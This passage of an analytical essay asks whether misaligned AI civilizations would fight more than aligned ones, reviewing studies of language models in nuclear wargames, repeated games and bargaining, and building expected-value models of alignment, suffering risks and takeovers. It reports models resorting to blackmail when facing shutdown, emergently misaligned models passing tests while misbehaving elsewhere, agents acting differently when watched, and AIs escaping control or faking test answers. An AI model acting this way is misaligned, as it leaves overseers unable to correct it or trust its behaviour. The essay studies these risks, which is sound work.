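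At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's move beyond what it had chosen. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

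No model made even a minimal concession. From the standpoint of bargaining theory, this is the most worrying result, because most settlements require a concession from at least one side. But the design of the games may explain much of it. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks. A model that treated the game as a contest had little reason to look for a division that both sides preferred to war.

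GPT-5.2 also behaved differently under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline, and lost all of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. A shift in power between civilizations would create a similar deadline for the declining side, so a model's restraint in calm conditions is weak evidence of how it would act during such a shift.

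In a game between two copies of Claude, each found the other highly credible, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict, which fits Clifton's warning about credible threats. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals and stayed at peace. Credibility itself seems to have mattered less than what each side was credibly committed to doing, although one game per pair can't establish this.

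A much larger test had less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

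GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so different models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged roughly 16 turns, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would use one in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 used one in 64 percent of its games. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's prompts and from provocations that build up over a game.

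The answers in the larger study were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference evidently came from what the models had learned about each country, so their answers don't show a fixed tendency toward conflict.

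The fixed menu of options may also have made the models look less cooperative than they are. In a follow-up on arms control, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". The models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on some condition. Such conditional promises allow programs that read each other's code to avoid conflict.

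### Repeated games and bargaining

Abstract games leave out the history and rhetoric of a nuclear crisis, which makes it easier to see how a model responds to given payoffs. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 such games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot versions.

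Companies had trained all these models to be useful to customers, so this general kind of training doesn't determine how cooperative a model is. Cooperation also varied within companies, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over successive releases of OpenAI's smaller models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over those of Google's Flash models. If a few rounds of product development can change cooperativeness this much, a civilization's later behavior may depend on details that have little to do with whether its AI serves its founders.

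Models that cooperated more often elsewhere did not demand less in bargaining. When models from different developers bargained, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the total. Two models that each demanded 51 percent would together have claimed 102 percent, slightly more than there was to divide.

In the last round of a ten-round game, a player can betray the other without being punished. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in that round 57 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. An AI that behaved like Gemini could be a reliable neighbor to a civilization able to retaliate, but would become dangerous once a single attack could decide the conflict.

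*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test of alignment training. It compares seven families of small open models at three stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. The second has also learned from example answers, and the third, which the paper labels "Aligned", has had further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds.

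Models from later training stages cooperated less. Giving the models a history of the last 40 rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 11 percentage points in the "Aligned" models and about 1 point in the base models. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that rewarded cooperation most, base models with the longer history cooperated 54 percent of the time and "Aligned" models 12 percent.

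The base models cooperated between 53 and 54 percent of the time in that game even when the reward for cooperating was much lower, as one would expect if they were choosing almost at random. A base model also has no unintended goal that it pursues against its makers' wishes, so it is a poor stand-in for a misaligned AI. For these reasons, the result doesn't show that aligned civilizations would cooperate less. It is more useful as a warning about memory, because a longer record gives an agent more chances to find a reason for distrust, and civilizations would have very long records.

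*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), an older paper, supports the same conclusion. In its tests, GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after the other player betrayed it once. Two such players would face the same danger as the unforgiving neighbors described earlier.

Greed, like the other traits, does the most harm when several parties share it. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an experiment in which several models negotiate a joint project, some of them instructed to be greedy. The group did worse when everyone was greedy. When only one particular party was greedy, two of the models reached broad agreements more often than before, perhaps because the others conceded earlier.

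### Measured attitudes to risk

The best evidence that alignment training affects risk appetite comes from one small model. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of their study of risk and alignment, describes training Mistral 7B to be harmless, helpful and honest. Before this training, the model was mostly risk-neutral. After training on all three qualities, 98 percent of its responses were risk-averse, and it invested less in a risky asset. Telling it to love risk did not easily undo the change.

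Newer models follow a different pattern. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, below its average payout of 10, while the researchers count GPT-5.6's valuation as exactly risk-neutral. If those attitudes carried over to the running example of a war that destroys a fifth of a region, GPT-4.1 would accept any share above about 0.30 and GPT-5.6 any share above 0.40. Two negotiators like GPT-5.6 would therefore have a bargaining range about half as wide as two like GPT-4.1.

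Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one. That would explain why rewording the question hardly affects most of them, and it would mean that the test measures how models solve puzzles more than a lasting attitude toward risk. The same models become more cautious when more money is at stake. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Opus 5's discount for risk grew from about 5 to 15 percent, while GPT-5.6 started out risk-neutral and ended with a discount of about 8 percent.

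Five of the nine models in the main comparison behaved differently depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were at least as cautious when deciding for a human as for any other recipient. In place of gambles worth 10 tokens on average, Kimi K3 accepted a guaranteed 7.76 tokens when it decided for a person and 9.60 when it decided for itself, while Claude Opus 5 accepted 7.98 and 9.10. The other four models behaved the same for every recipient, and the tokens had no real value. The results slightly support the guess that an AI serving people would bargain more cautiously than the same AI serving itself.

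None of the nine was strongly risk-seeking. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) likewise found that six models showed a narrower range of risk attitudes than 100 people did across tasks in navigation, medicine and finance. Most of the models kept their relative order of risk-taking from one task to another. If misaligned AIs had similar training, they might vary less in their willingness to take risks than human rulers do, though a process that selected AIs for seizing power could favor the rare risk-seeking ones.

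### Spite, which nobody has measured directly

A simple test for spite would let a model give up its own points to destroy those of a rival who had done nothing wrong and posed no threat. The most it would give up per point destroyed would equal α, the weight that a spiteful agent puts on its rival's loss. Macé and colleagues planned concrete tests for spite, but the published experiments measure only related behaviors.

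*Outraged AI* (2025) tested a related behavior, punishing unfairness. Models and people watched one player divide 30 points with another, sometimes as unevenly as 20 to 10, and could give up something to punish the divider. The study found that when models enforced fairness, they gave more weight to emotion than to what they had to give up. But this is at worst vengefulness, and it doesn't show how the punisher would treat an innocent stranger.

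Training can also make a model more selfish. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for maximizing its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative partner, and the model learned to exploit the partner. It then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one where it could share money with a stranger who had no say. The researchers describe the change as a move toward individualism. An individualist (α = 0) is indifferent to others' gains and losses, so this training seems to have removed some goodwill without adding malice.

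### Blackmail and the human record

In 2025 Anthropic placed leading models in fictional workplaces where they faced conflicting goals or the prospect of being switched off. Many resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful strategies, sometimes after acknowledging that this was unethical. Sornette, Lera and Wu argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) that this should not be surprising.

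Sornette and colleagues start their argument from the texts that language models learn from, which include contracts, treaties, lawsuits and histories of war as well as everyday kindness. They use a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske that sorts human relationships into four kinds: sharing within a group, obeying or giving orders, keeping things even, and trading at a price. Blackmail combines giving orders with trading, because one party forces the other to trade something for its silence. On this view, it lies at the far end of a scale that also includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

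Sornette and colleagues argue that training on human feedback makes a model's cooperative patterns more prominent but leaves the coercive ones in place. The coercive patterns can return when stakes are high, when power is unequal and when the model has no easy way out. In Payne's tests, GPT-5.2 showed restraint until a deadline meant certain defeat, which fits this description well. But almost any result could fit a theory in which models learn both kindness and coercion from people, and Sornette and colleagues don't report an experiment that could have contradicted theirs.

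Models can make the kind of threats that many people would make. In a transcript from *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), three models play Chicken, in which a player gains by going straight while the other gives way. One model accuses another of betraying it again and warns that it and the third player will both go straight unless the accused model makes a commitment.

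If the argument holds, a misaligned AI trained on human text might bargain much as people do. It would know how to threaten and take revenge, but also how to take turns, name a price and save face. Alignment would then make less difference to how a civilization bargained, since aligned and misaligned AIs would both have learned from human text. An AI built by another species would have learned from that species' text instead, so how an AI bargained might depend more on which species built it than on whether it was aligned with that species.

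The evidence that models behave so much like people is mixed. Payne notes that human leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, even in crises, while the models used them readily. He also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Affonso's games, some models cooperated far more than people did in the last round, and others far less.

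Models are also trained on what people write about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that this text can be self-fulfilling, with models becoming less aligned when they are trained on many stories of treacherous machines. A misaligned AI might therefore copy the machines in human fiction, which are often worse at compromise than the people who wrote them. But whatever an AI learns from text may not last through long training on other tasks, let alone through millions of years of rewriting itself.

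### The missing comparison

Researchers already know how to make misaligned models, which they could use to test directly whether misalignment makes conflict more likely. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, often starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. This is called *emergent misalignment*. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports misaligned responses in as many as 50 percent of cases. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned responses 27 to 35 percent of the time.

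*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used publicly released versions of some of these models to test how far bad advice shifts a model's preference for harmless tasks. In a small Llama model, two of the three kinds of advice reversed the preference. In the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, all three weakened it only modestly. So results from small models could overstate the effect in large ones.

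A few studies come close to the missing comparison between aligned and misaligned models. Jiao and colleagues tested one model before and after training that made it exploitative, but they used simple tests of generosity, with no option to fight. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained one version of GPT-4o to be rational and self-interested and another to follow a Kantian rule, roughly to act as everyone should. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where players move in turn, the self-interested version often failed to return cooperation, while the moral version cooperated more than 90 percent of the time when there was little to gain from betrayal. The moral version always proposed an even split of money, but it rejected about half of other players' offers.

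A proper experiment would compare three versions of one capable model: the original, one trained on harmful advice, and a control trained on the same amount of good advice. Each version would bargain over a prize against the same set of opponents, with the option of starting a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. The versions would then bargain against each other.

| Trait | What each version would face |
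|---|---|
| Appetite for risk | A choice between a sure share and a war it has an even chance of winning |
| Threats | A chance to announce a punishment, and later to carry it out at a loss |
| Spite | A chance to pay to destroy the points of a rival that can no longer compete |
| Commitment | A last round in which nobody can punish a broken promise |

To distinguish a war rate of 15 percent from one of 10 percent with reasonable confidence, the researchers would need each version to play about 700 games. They would also have to decide how to interpret a model that is misaligned only part of the time. If 30 percent of its moves were hostile, each independent of the others, it would make at least one hostile move in 97 percent of ten-move negotiations, and one might be enough to start a war with an unforgiving opponent.

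A more serious problem is that these models behave badly in scattered ways that don't serve any particular goal, whereas an AI that had taken over a planet would presumably have a goal and pursue it competently. A fourth version, trained to care only about a harmless object such as paperclips, would represent that kind of AI better. If these models fought and the paperclip version negotiated a settlement, "misaligned" would be too broad a category to predict much about conflict.

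### How far the results carry

Almost all this evidence comes from role-play. A model that launches missiles in a story may be writing the kind of story that the prompt suggests. Role-play can also understate aggression. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) ran 2,700 games about dividing money and found that models failed to stay in character when told to be extremely uncooperative. An ordinary model asked to play a ruthless AI may therefore act less ruthlessly than a real one would.

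*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that an AI agent negotiating for someone behaves differently when that person is present. Misbehavior can also depend on cues that testers don't think to include. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that after some repairs, emergently misaligned models pass standard tests but still misbehave in contexts that resemble the original training. A neighboring civilization that tested an alien AI could be misled in the same way, even if nobody meant to deceive it.

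Current models also lack the abilities and stakes that would matter most between civilizations. They don't own territory, can't make a binding commitment by rewriting themselves, and lose nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. The tests do show that training can separately change a model's caution, selfishness and willingness to cooperate, sometimes by accident. But the bargaining habits of models in 2026 are weak evidence about their successors in 2027, unless something such as an irrevocable commitment carries these early traits forward. The swings between releases in Affonso's data suggest as much.

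## What the comparison implies for the value of alignment

If human-aligned and misaligned civilizations would lose different amounts to conflict, that difference affects how valuable alignment work is. People usually leave it out and compare two peaceful futures, one shaped by what humans want and the other by whatever goals an AI happened to acquire.

### A simple model

Suppose a civilization's future would be worth *V* if it never fought, and that it has a probability *p* of a serious conflict that does harm *h*. With A for human-aligned and M for misaligned, the gain from alignment is

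(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>M</sub>) − (*p*<sub>A</sub>*h*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>M</sub>*h*<sub>M</sub>).

The first bracket is the difference in value without conflict, and the second is the difference in expected harm. The numbers that follow are invented and only show how the parts combine.

Suppose a peaceful future is worth 100 units if the civilization is aligned and 0 if it isn't. The aligned civilization has a 1 percent chance of a conflict that does 1,000 units of harm, and the misaligned one has a 5 percent chance of a conflict that does 100. Their expected harms are 10 and 5, a difference of 5, so the gain from alignment is 100 − 5 = 95. The aligned civilization's expected loss from conflict is twice as large, but the extra loss is small compared with the value of its peaceful future.

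Aligned values may attract crueler threats. If this raises the harm in the aligned case from 1,000 to 20,000, the expected harm becomes 200 and the gain becomes 100 − 195 = −95. The gain falls to zero at a harm of 10,500, where the conflict is 105 times as bad as the peaceful future is good.

The value of 0 for a misaligned future is also disputable. An AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain if that were the simplest way to control them. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific reactions, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage open-ended play and learning. An AI that wanted obedient workers might therefore give them only negative emotions. If this made its future worth −50, the gain from alignment would rise from 95 to 145. But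 one AI safety researcher's very uncertain guesses imply that a future under misaligned AI would have about a sixth of the value of one under human control, which would reduce the gain to about 78.

### How bad could a carried-out threat be?

Whether the harm could reach 20,000 units depends on ethics as well as technology. Classical utilitarians think misery is as bad as equally intense happiness is good. On that view, if a civilization's whole territory, filled with happy lives, is worth 100 units, an enemy would have to fill 200 times as much territory with equally intense misery to do 20,000 units of harm.

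An enemy could instead design minds that suffer far more intensely than ordinary people enjoy life. At 1,000 times the intensity, a fifth of the territory would be enough. But the utilitarian civilization could use similar technology to create minds 1,000 times as happy, raising the value of its peaceful future to 100,000. For a classical utilitarian, the threat outweighs the peaceful future only if intense suffering is much easier to produce than intense happiness, or if the civilization chooses not to create the happier minds.

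Other moral views give the suffering more weight or the happiness less. The table evaluates the first set of invented numbers under some of the views that Sotala and Gloor discuss. It keeps the misaligned civilization's expected harm at 5, assuming that its wars hurt some bystanders.

| Moral view | Value of a peaceful aligned future | Harm from an aligned civilization's conflict | Gain from alignment |
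|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | 100 | 1,000 | 95 |
| The suffering of the worst-off counts ten times as much | 100 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Creating happy people has no value, but helping existing people does | 1 | 1,000 | −4 |
| Happiness is only the absence of suffering | 0 | 1,000 | −5 |
| Nothing can outweigh torture | Irrelevant if torture is at stake | No upper limit | Depends on which civilization leads to less torture |

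The gain becomes negative in two rows, even though the harm is still only 1,000, because people with these views see little value in filling galaxies with happy lives. This doesn't mean they should prefer misaligned AI, because if its workers suffered enough to make its future worth −20, the gains in those two rows would become 16 and 15. Someone who thinks nothing can outweigh torture would also have to count every worker and simulated creature that a misaligned AI might torment.

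Views based on rights fit the model less well. Someone who believes every mind has a right not to be tortured would object to the threat, but might also refuse to add up violations and weigh them against benefits. They could support alignment on the grounds that people have a right not to lose control of their own world.

### If others would use the space anyway

The model so far assumes that nobody else uses the space if Earth's civilization never spreads. Maxime Riché drops this assumption in a series of essays that includes *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources*. Riché estimates that other civilizations would claim 84 percent of the resources humanity could have reached and do 90 percent as much good with them. On these estimates, others would recover about 0.84 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75 of the value lost if Earth produced no spacefaring civilization.

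In Riché's model, an aligned civilization from Earth has a value of 1 and a misaligned one has a value of 0. Other species may also fail at alignment, so leaving space to them is worth 0.75 times the average value of an expanding civilization from Earth. In the optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds half the time and always leads to expansion, while a misaligned AI expands only half the time. Two-thirds of the expanding civilizations are then aligned, and leaving space to other species is worth 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. A misaligned AI that expands is worse than no civilization from Earth, because it takes space that others might have used well.

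This changes which efforts do the most good. The table shows how much value each effort would add if it changed the outcome in the optimistic scenario.

| Effort | If nobody else would use the space | If others would recover 75 percent of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a disaster that would keep Earth's civilization from expanding | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.50 |
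| Making an expanding civilization aligned instead of misaligned | 1 | 1 |

Alignment is still the most valuable outcome. Keeping a misaligned AI from colonizing space was worthless when nobody else would use the space, but it is now worth half as much as alignment. Riché suggests that developers could train early AIs to be averse to colonizing space, then remove the aversion if humans stay in control.

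### How firm are the two inputs?

Riché got the 84 percent by measuring areas on a graph from a 2022 simulation study by Cook. A more conservative model from 2019 gives 64 percent. Both figures assume evidential decision theory, applied to the exact copies of humanity that a large enough universe would contain. Up to a point, universes with more civilizations contain more copies of humanity, so they get more weight in the decision. Causal decision theory gives more weight to nearly empty universes, since a civilization can claim the most space there.

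On this causal view, the share that others would recover is at most 50 percent according to one of the two studies and at most 1 percent according to the other. If the rest of the optimistic scenario stays the same, lowering the share from 64 to 50 percent reduces the value of leaving space to others from 0.38 to at most 0.30. Lowering it to 1 percent reduces the value to less than 0.01, which makes a misaligned AI hardly worse than an empty region.

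Smaller corrections could lower or raise the 84 percent figure. Riché roughly estimates that stars burning out before other civilizations arrive would reduce it to 79 percent. But Earth may stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve here and expand in their place. A misaligned AI that stayed on Earth could prevent that.

The 90 percent figure is closer to a guess. Riché argues that nobody can predict what any civilization will do over billions of years, so we should treat humanity as typical unless we have strong evidence that it is unusual. Evolution, trade and the need to cooperate may also limit how different the founders of spacefaring civilizations can be. However, Riché's 80 percent range for this ratio runs from 0.25 to 2. Leaving space to others is worth 0.14 at the low end of that range and 1.12 at the high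 end, which is more than an aligned civilization from Earth is worth.

A critic replied that if people know this little, they can't justify any estimate, including one of near equality. I find this objection strong. People can still get a number by averaging over the possibilities, but nobody has observed an alien civilization that would let them check whether the number is roughly right.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that misaligned AI is worth nothing. If misaligned civilizations, wherever they come from, are instead worth a sixth as much as aligned ones, misaligned expansion is worth 0.17. Leaving space to others is still better in the optimistic scenario, at 0.54. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, where alignment succeeds only 1 percent of the time, leaving space to others is worth about 0.14, slightly less than misaligned expansion, because most of the others would be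 misaligned too and some of the space would go unused.

### Adding conflict to the model

Civilizations in Riché's model claim space but never fight over it. In the optimistic scenario, leaving space to other civilizations is worth 50 and misaligned expansion is worth 0, on a scale where an aligned civilization from Earth is worth 100. Conflict would reduce all three values, including the value of leaving space to others, because those civilizations would still meet one another.

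Suppose the expected harm from conflict is 70 if Earth's civilization is aligned, 5 if it is misaligned and 10 if it doesn't expand. Subtracting these from the values before conflict, which are 100, 0 and 50, gives totals of 30, −5 and 40. Not expanding is then the best outcome, followed by alignment and then misalignment. With these values, misalignment becomes preferable to alignment only if conflict does over 100 units more harm in the aligned case than in the misaligned one. Not expanding becomes preferable once the aligned case has over 50 units more harm from conflict than the case without expansion. Someone who expects conflict to be very harmful therefore has reason to doubt expansion before they have reason to doubt alignment.

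The totals also depend on whose suffering they include. A misaligned AI from Earth might threaten compassionate neighbors with torture, and an impartial calculation has to include those victims too.

Suppose Earth's civilization has one neighbor, and a meeting between a misaligned civilization and a compassionate aligned one has a 2 percent chance of causing harm of 20,000, for an expected harm of 400. If other meetings are harmless and peaceful alignment is again worth 100 more than peaceful misalignment, Earth's gain from alignment depends on what kind of neighbor it has.

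| Chance that the neighbor is aligned and compassionate | Expected harm if Earth's AI is aligned | Expected harm if Earth's AI is misaligned | Gain from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | 80 | −140 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 80% | 80 | 320 | 340 |

The gain from alignment is positive if the chance that a neighbor is compassionate is above 37.5 percent. The earlier example, with a gain of −95, assumed that the misaligned civilization's conflicts did at most 100 units of harm, and it left out any cruelty toward a compassionate neighbor. When that cruelty is included, alignment does more harm than good only if most neighbors are misaligned or indifferent.

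Alignment on Earth prevents more cruelty if other species usually succeed at alignment too. If they nearly always fail, a compassionate civilization would be an unusual and tempting target for threats. This assumes that misaligned AIs would make such threats and that the target has no surrogate goal to redirect them.

### Could better aim make things worse?

Researchers have also debated whether AI safety work increases the risk of astronomical suffering even if there are no aliens. Much of this work makes human extinction less likely. But some AIs that would kill everyone would have no interest in creating minds that suffer, and would meet no one they could influence by doing so. The worry is that preventing those extinctions could allow worse futures.

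One reply compares building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is an AI that wants what people want. Some areas near the bullseye have very negative scores, because an AI with almost the right goals may care about minds but treat them terribly. An AI that wants only paperclips is like a dart that misses the board, which scores zero.

On this view, better aim does harm only if most darts would otherwise miss the board. The researcher who made the comparison thinks most would hit it anyway, at least for the type of AI he considers most likely, because every developer wants an AI that does what they ask and the obvious training methods should get its goals at least roughly right. Further safety work would then mostly correct goals that were already close to right.

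The starting point matters, as some made-up scores show. Suppose a bullseye scores 100, a near miss −500 and a dart off the board 0.

| Starting point | Bullseyes, near misses and darts off the board | After better aim | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most darts miss the board | 10%, 20%, 70% | 30%, 40%, 30% | −90 to −170 |
| Every dart hits the board | 50%, 50%, 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% | −200 to −80 |

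The person who raised the worry rejected both parts of the reply. First, training might produce arbitrary goals, such as wanting a camera to see only white, so some AIs could still end up with values far from human ones. Second, even if every AI ended up with roughly human values, aligning them more closely might not reduce suffering, because an AI that cares more about sentient minds may create more of them and get into worse conflicts with others.

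The bullseye's score depends on conflict. If threats lowered it from 100 to −100, better aim would still help when every dart hits the board, raising the average from −300 to −220, because a near miss would still be worse than a bullseye. But when most darts miss the board, lowering the bullseye's score makes better aim look even more harmful. The dispute therefore depends largely on what AIs would want without extra safety work, and tests of current models can't settle that for much more powerful ones.

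The two sides also disagreed about how to act under this much uncertainty. The defender of safety work argued that a clear and specific benefit should outweigh a vague possibility of harm, just as a firefighter sprays a burning wall without worrying about possible side effects. The skeptic thought the possible harms were about as specific as the benefits. I think the answer depends on the project. A test that catches reversed goals has few plausible drawbacks, whereas work that gives an AI a detailed picture of human values could make near misses more likely.

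Sotala and Gloor expect general alignment work to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering, because most people don't want such suffering. An aligned superintelligence that controlled the world could also stop people from creating minds to torture for entertainment, and prevent competition from forcing everyone to sacrifice what they value.

But goals that are mostly right could also be dangerous. In Victorian London, some people opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to a value like this could preserve a great deal of pain while faithfully following something people once believed. The benefits of a single ruling AI would also be limited to its own territory. It could outlaw torture there, but it would still have to bargain with a neighbor that allowed it.

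### Combining alignment with protection against suffering

Another response to the dispute is to combine alignment work with separate work on preventing the worst outcomes. Companies would try to make their AIs do what they want even if every researcher motivated by safety quit, so it is unclear whether a little more alignment work raises or lowers the risk of astronomical suffering, and the average effect is probably small. Measures aimed directly at this risk could have a larger and more predictable effect, so doing both kinds of work could reduce the risks of both misalignment and astronomical suffering.

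In the simple model with a harm of 20,000, halving the aligned civilization's chance of conflict from 1 to 0.5 percent raises the gain from alignment from −95 to 5. Reducing the chance to 0.25 percent raises the gain to 55. People who disagree about how to weigh happiness against suffering could all support combining alignment with a lower chance of conflict. Sotala and Gloor similarly recommend looking for measures that make either extinction or astronomical suffering less likely without making the other more likely.

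Possible measures include keeping an AI's goals far from their opposite, avoiding training that rewards spite, and discouraging early AIs from reasoning about distant superintelligences before they can do so safely. Sotala and Gloor also suggest giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal to switch to if its main goal fails certain safety checks. They caution against making the fallback goal the reduction of suffering, because other superintelligences could then create suffering to coerce the AI.

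The main weakness of this plan is that it relies on predictions about a world very different from today's. Its defenders reply that agents tend to preserve their goals and pursue them in any environment, so shaping the first powerful AIs may be one of the few ways to influence the distant future. Their argument is more plausible for spite and irrevocable commitments than for traits that competition or later learning would change. The plan also fails if alignment work takes all the money and leaves none for the protective measures.

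### If alignment fails

Some of these measures could help even if an AI escapes human control. Forethought's *Project Ideas* recommends that such an AI lack spite and have diminishing returns to resources, among other traits. These traits would help it coexist with anyone of comparable power, such as humans who still had a chance of fighting back, other misaligned AIs on Earth, or aliens. *Project Ideas* also allows for a mild desire for retribution if it discourages bad behavior without escalating conflicts.

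Developers might be able to shape these traits even in an AI whose goals they failed to control, because some traits are much simpler than others. Human values contain so many details that no training process would produce them by accident, and willingness to accept correction may also be hard to instill. A lack of spite is simpler, and many ways of training might produce it. Researchers could vary the training data and methods, measure which traits result, and check whether those traits carry over to unfamiliar situations. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways and deploy the one that did best on tests for spite.

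If alignment fails, though, the obvious method of training an AI to behave well has presumably failed too. Training against spite might then change only how the model behaves in tests, and a model that knew what the tests were for could fake its answers. Zhang and colleagues partly succeeded in training a model to be cautious, which supports only a modest version of the argument.

How much these backup plans are worth depends on whether the neighbors' suffering counts. In the original model, the misaligned civilization's expected harm was 5, so halving it would prevent 2.5. In the model where the neighbors are compassionate half the time, the expected harm was 200, so halving it would prevent 100, which equals the difference in value between a peaceful aligned future and a peaceful misaligned one. If alignment has a 30 percent chance of failing, a backup plan that halves the harm in this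 second model is worth 30 in advance.

Developers could also try to make a misaligned AI care slightly about humans. An AI that wanted the resources of many galaxies would give up very little by leaving people the solar system. This outcome would matter most to those who value existing people and see little point in creating new ones. But trying to instill a larger share of human values would increase the risk of a near miss. An AI with a crude wish to let humans live as they like may be safer than one with a detailed but flawed idea of what is good for them.

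### Aligned AI in whose hands?

All these calculations treat "aligned" as one kind of future, but its value depends on the people whose wishes the AI follows. Suppose a peaceful aligned civilization is worth 100 under decent rulers and −500 under cruel ones, such as fanatics who want to punish their enemies forever. Before counting any harm from conflict, alignment is worth 40 on average if 10 percent of aligned civilizations have cruel rulers, and −20 if 20 percent do. The average is zero if one in six does. Keeping such people from seizing control could therefore add as much value as making alignment more reliable.

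In its essay on human and AI takeovers, Forethought leans toward the view that a takeover by a person or small group would be worse than one by AI. One reason it gives is that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AIs only for good behavior. Forethought acknowledges that this advantage may shrink as more training consists of automated tasks that reward only success.

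The essay also discusses a reason for the opposite conclusion. AI values might be better than human values on average but vary much more. Suppose nine in ten AIs score 20 for their values and the tenth scores −80, while nine in ten people score 10 and the tenth scores −20. The average AI is better, at 10 compared with 7. But if only those with negative scores seize power, an AI that seizes power is four times as bad as a person who does. Forethought finds this less worrying than it looks, partly because it expects even AIs that are willing to seize power to want things that humans can recognize as good.

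Forethought also expects a human ruler to be more likely than an AI to mishandle threats and commitments, because an AI able to seize power would be too competent to make such serious mistakes. It grants that a human ruler who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. I find the claim about AI competence the weakest part of the argument, because even highly capable agents can get trapped in commitment races if they bind themselves before they know enough. One reader recalled in a reply that earlier discussions had considered the same arguments and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. The disagreement is about what kinds of people and AIs would seize power, and there is almost no evidence about the AIs.

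Unlike either kind of takeover, an aligned AI that answers to many people would leave power widely shared, so people who want different things could trade. Someone who cares mainly about life on Earth could let a minority with strong moral aims use distant galaxies in return for safety at home. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) presents a combination of partial moral agreement and trade as a plausible route to a very good future, but warns that threats to destroy what others value could cancel the gains from trade or turn them into losses. If a minority would give up resources to prevent suffering, for example, others could extort it by threatening to cause suffering.

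Sharing power equally would leave this danger in place. Sotala and Gloor discuss an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there. If one in a million of the eight billion owners chose to torture minds, there would be 8,000 places of torture. Others might pay those owners to stop, which would give more owners a reason to threaten torture. To prevent this, the AI would have to attach rules against torture and extortion to every share.
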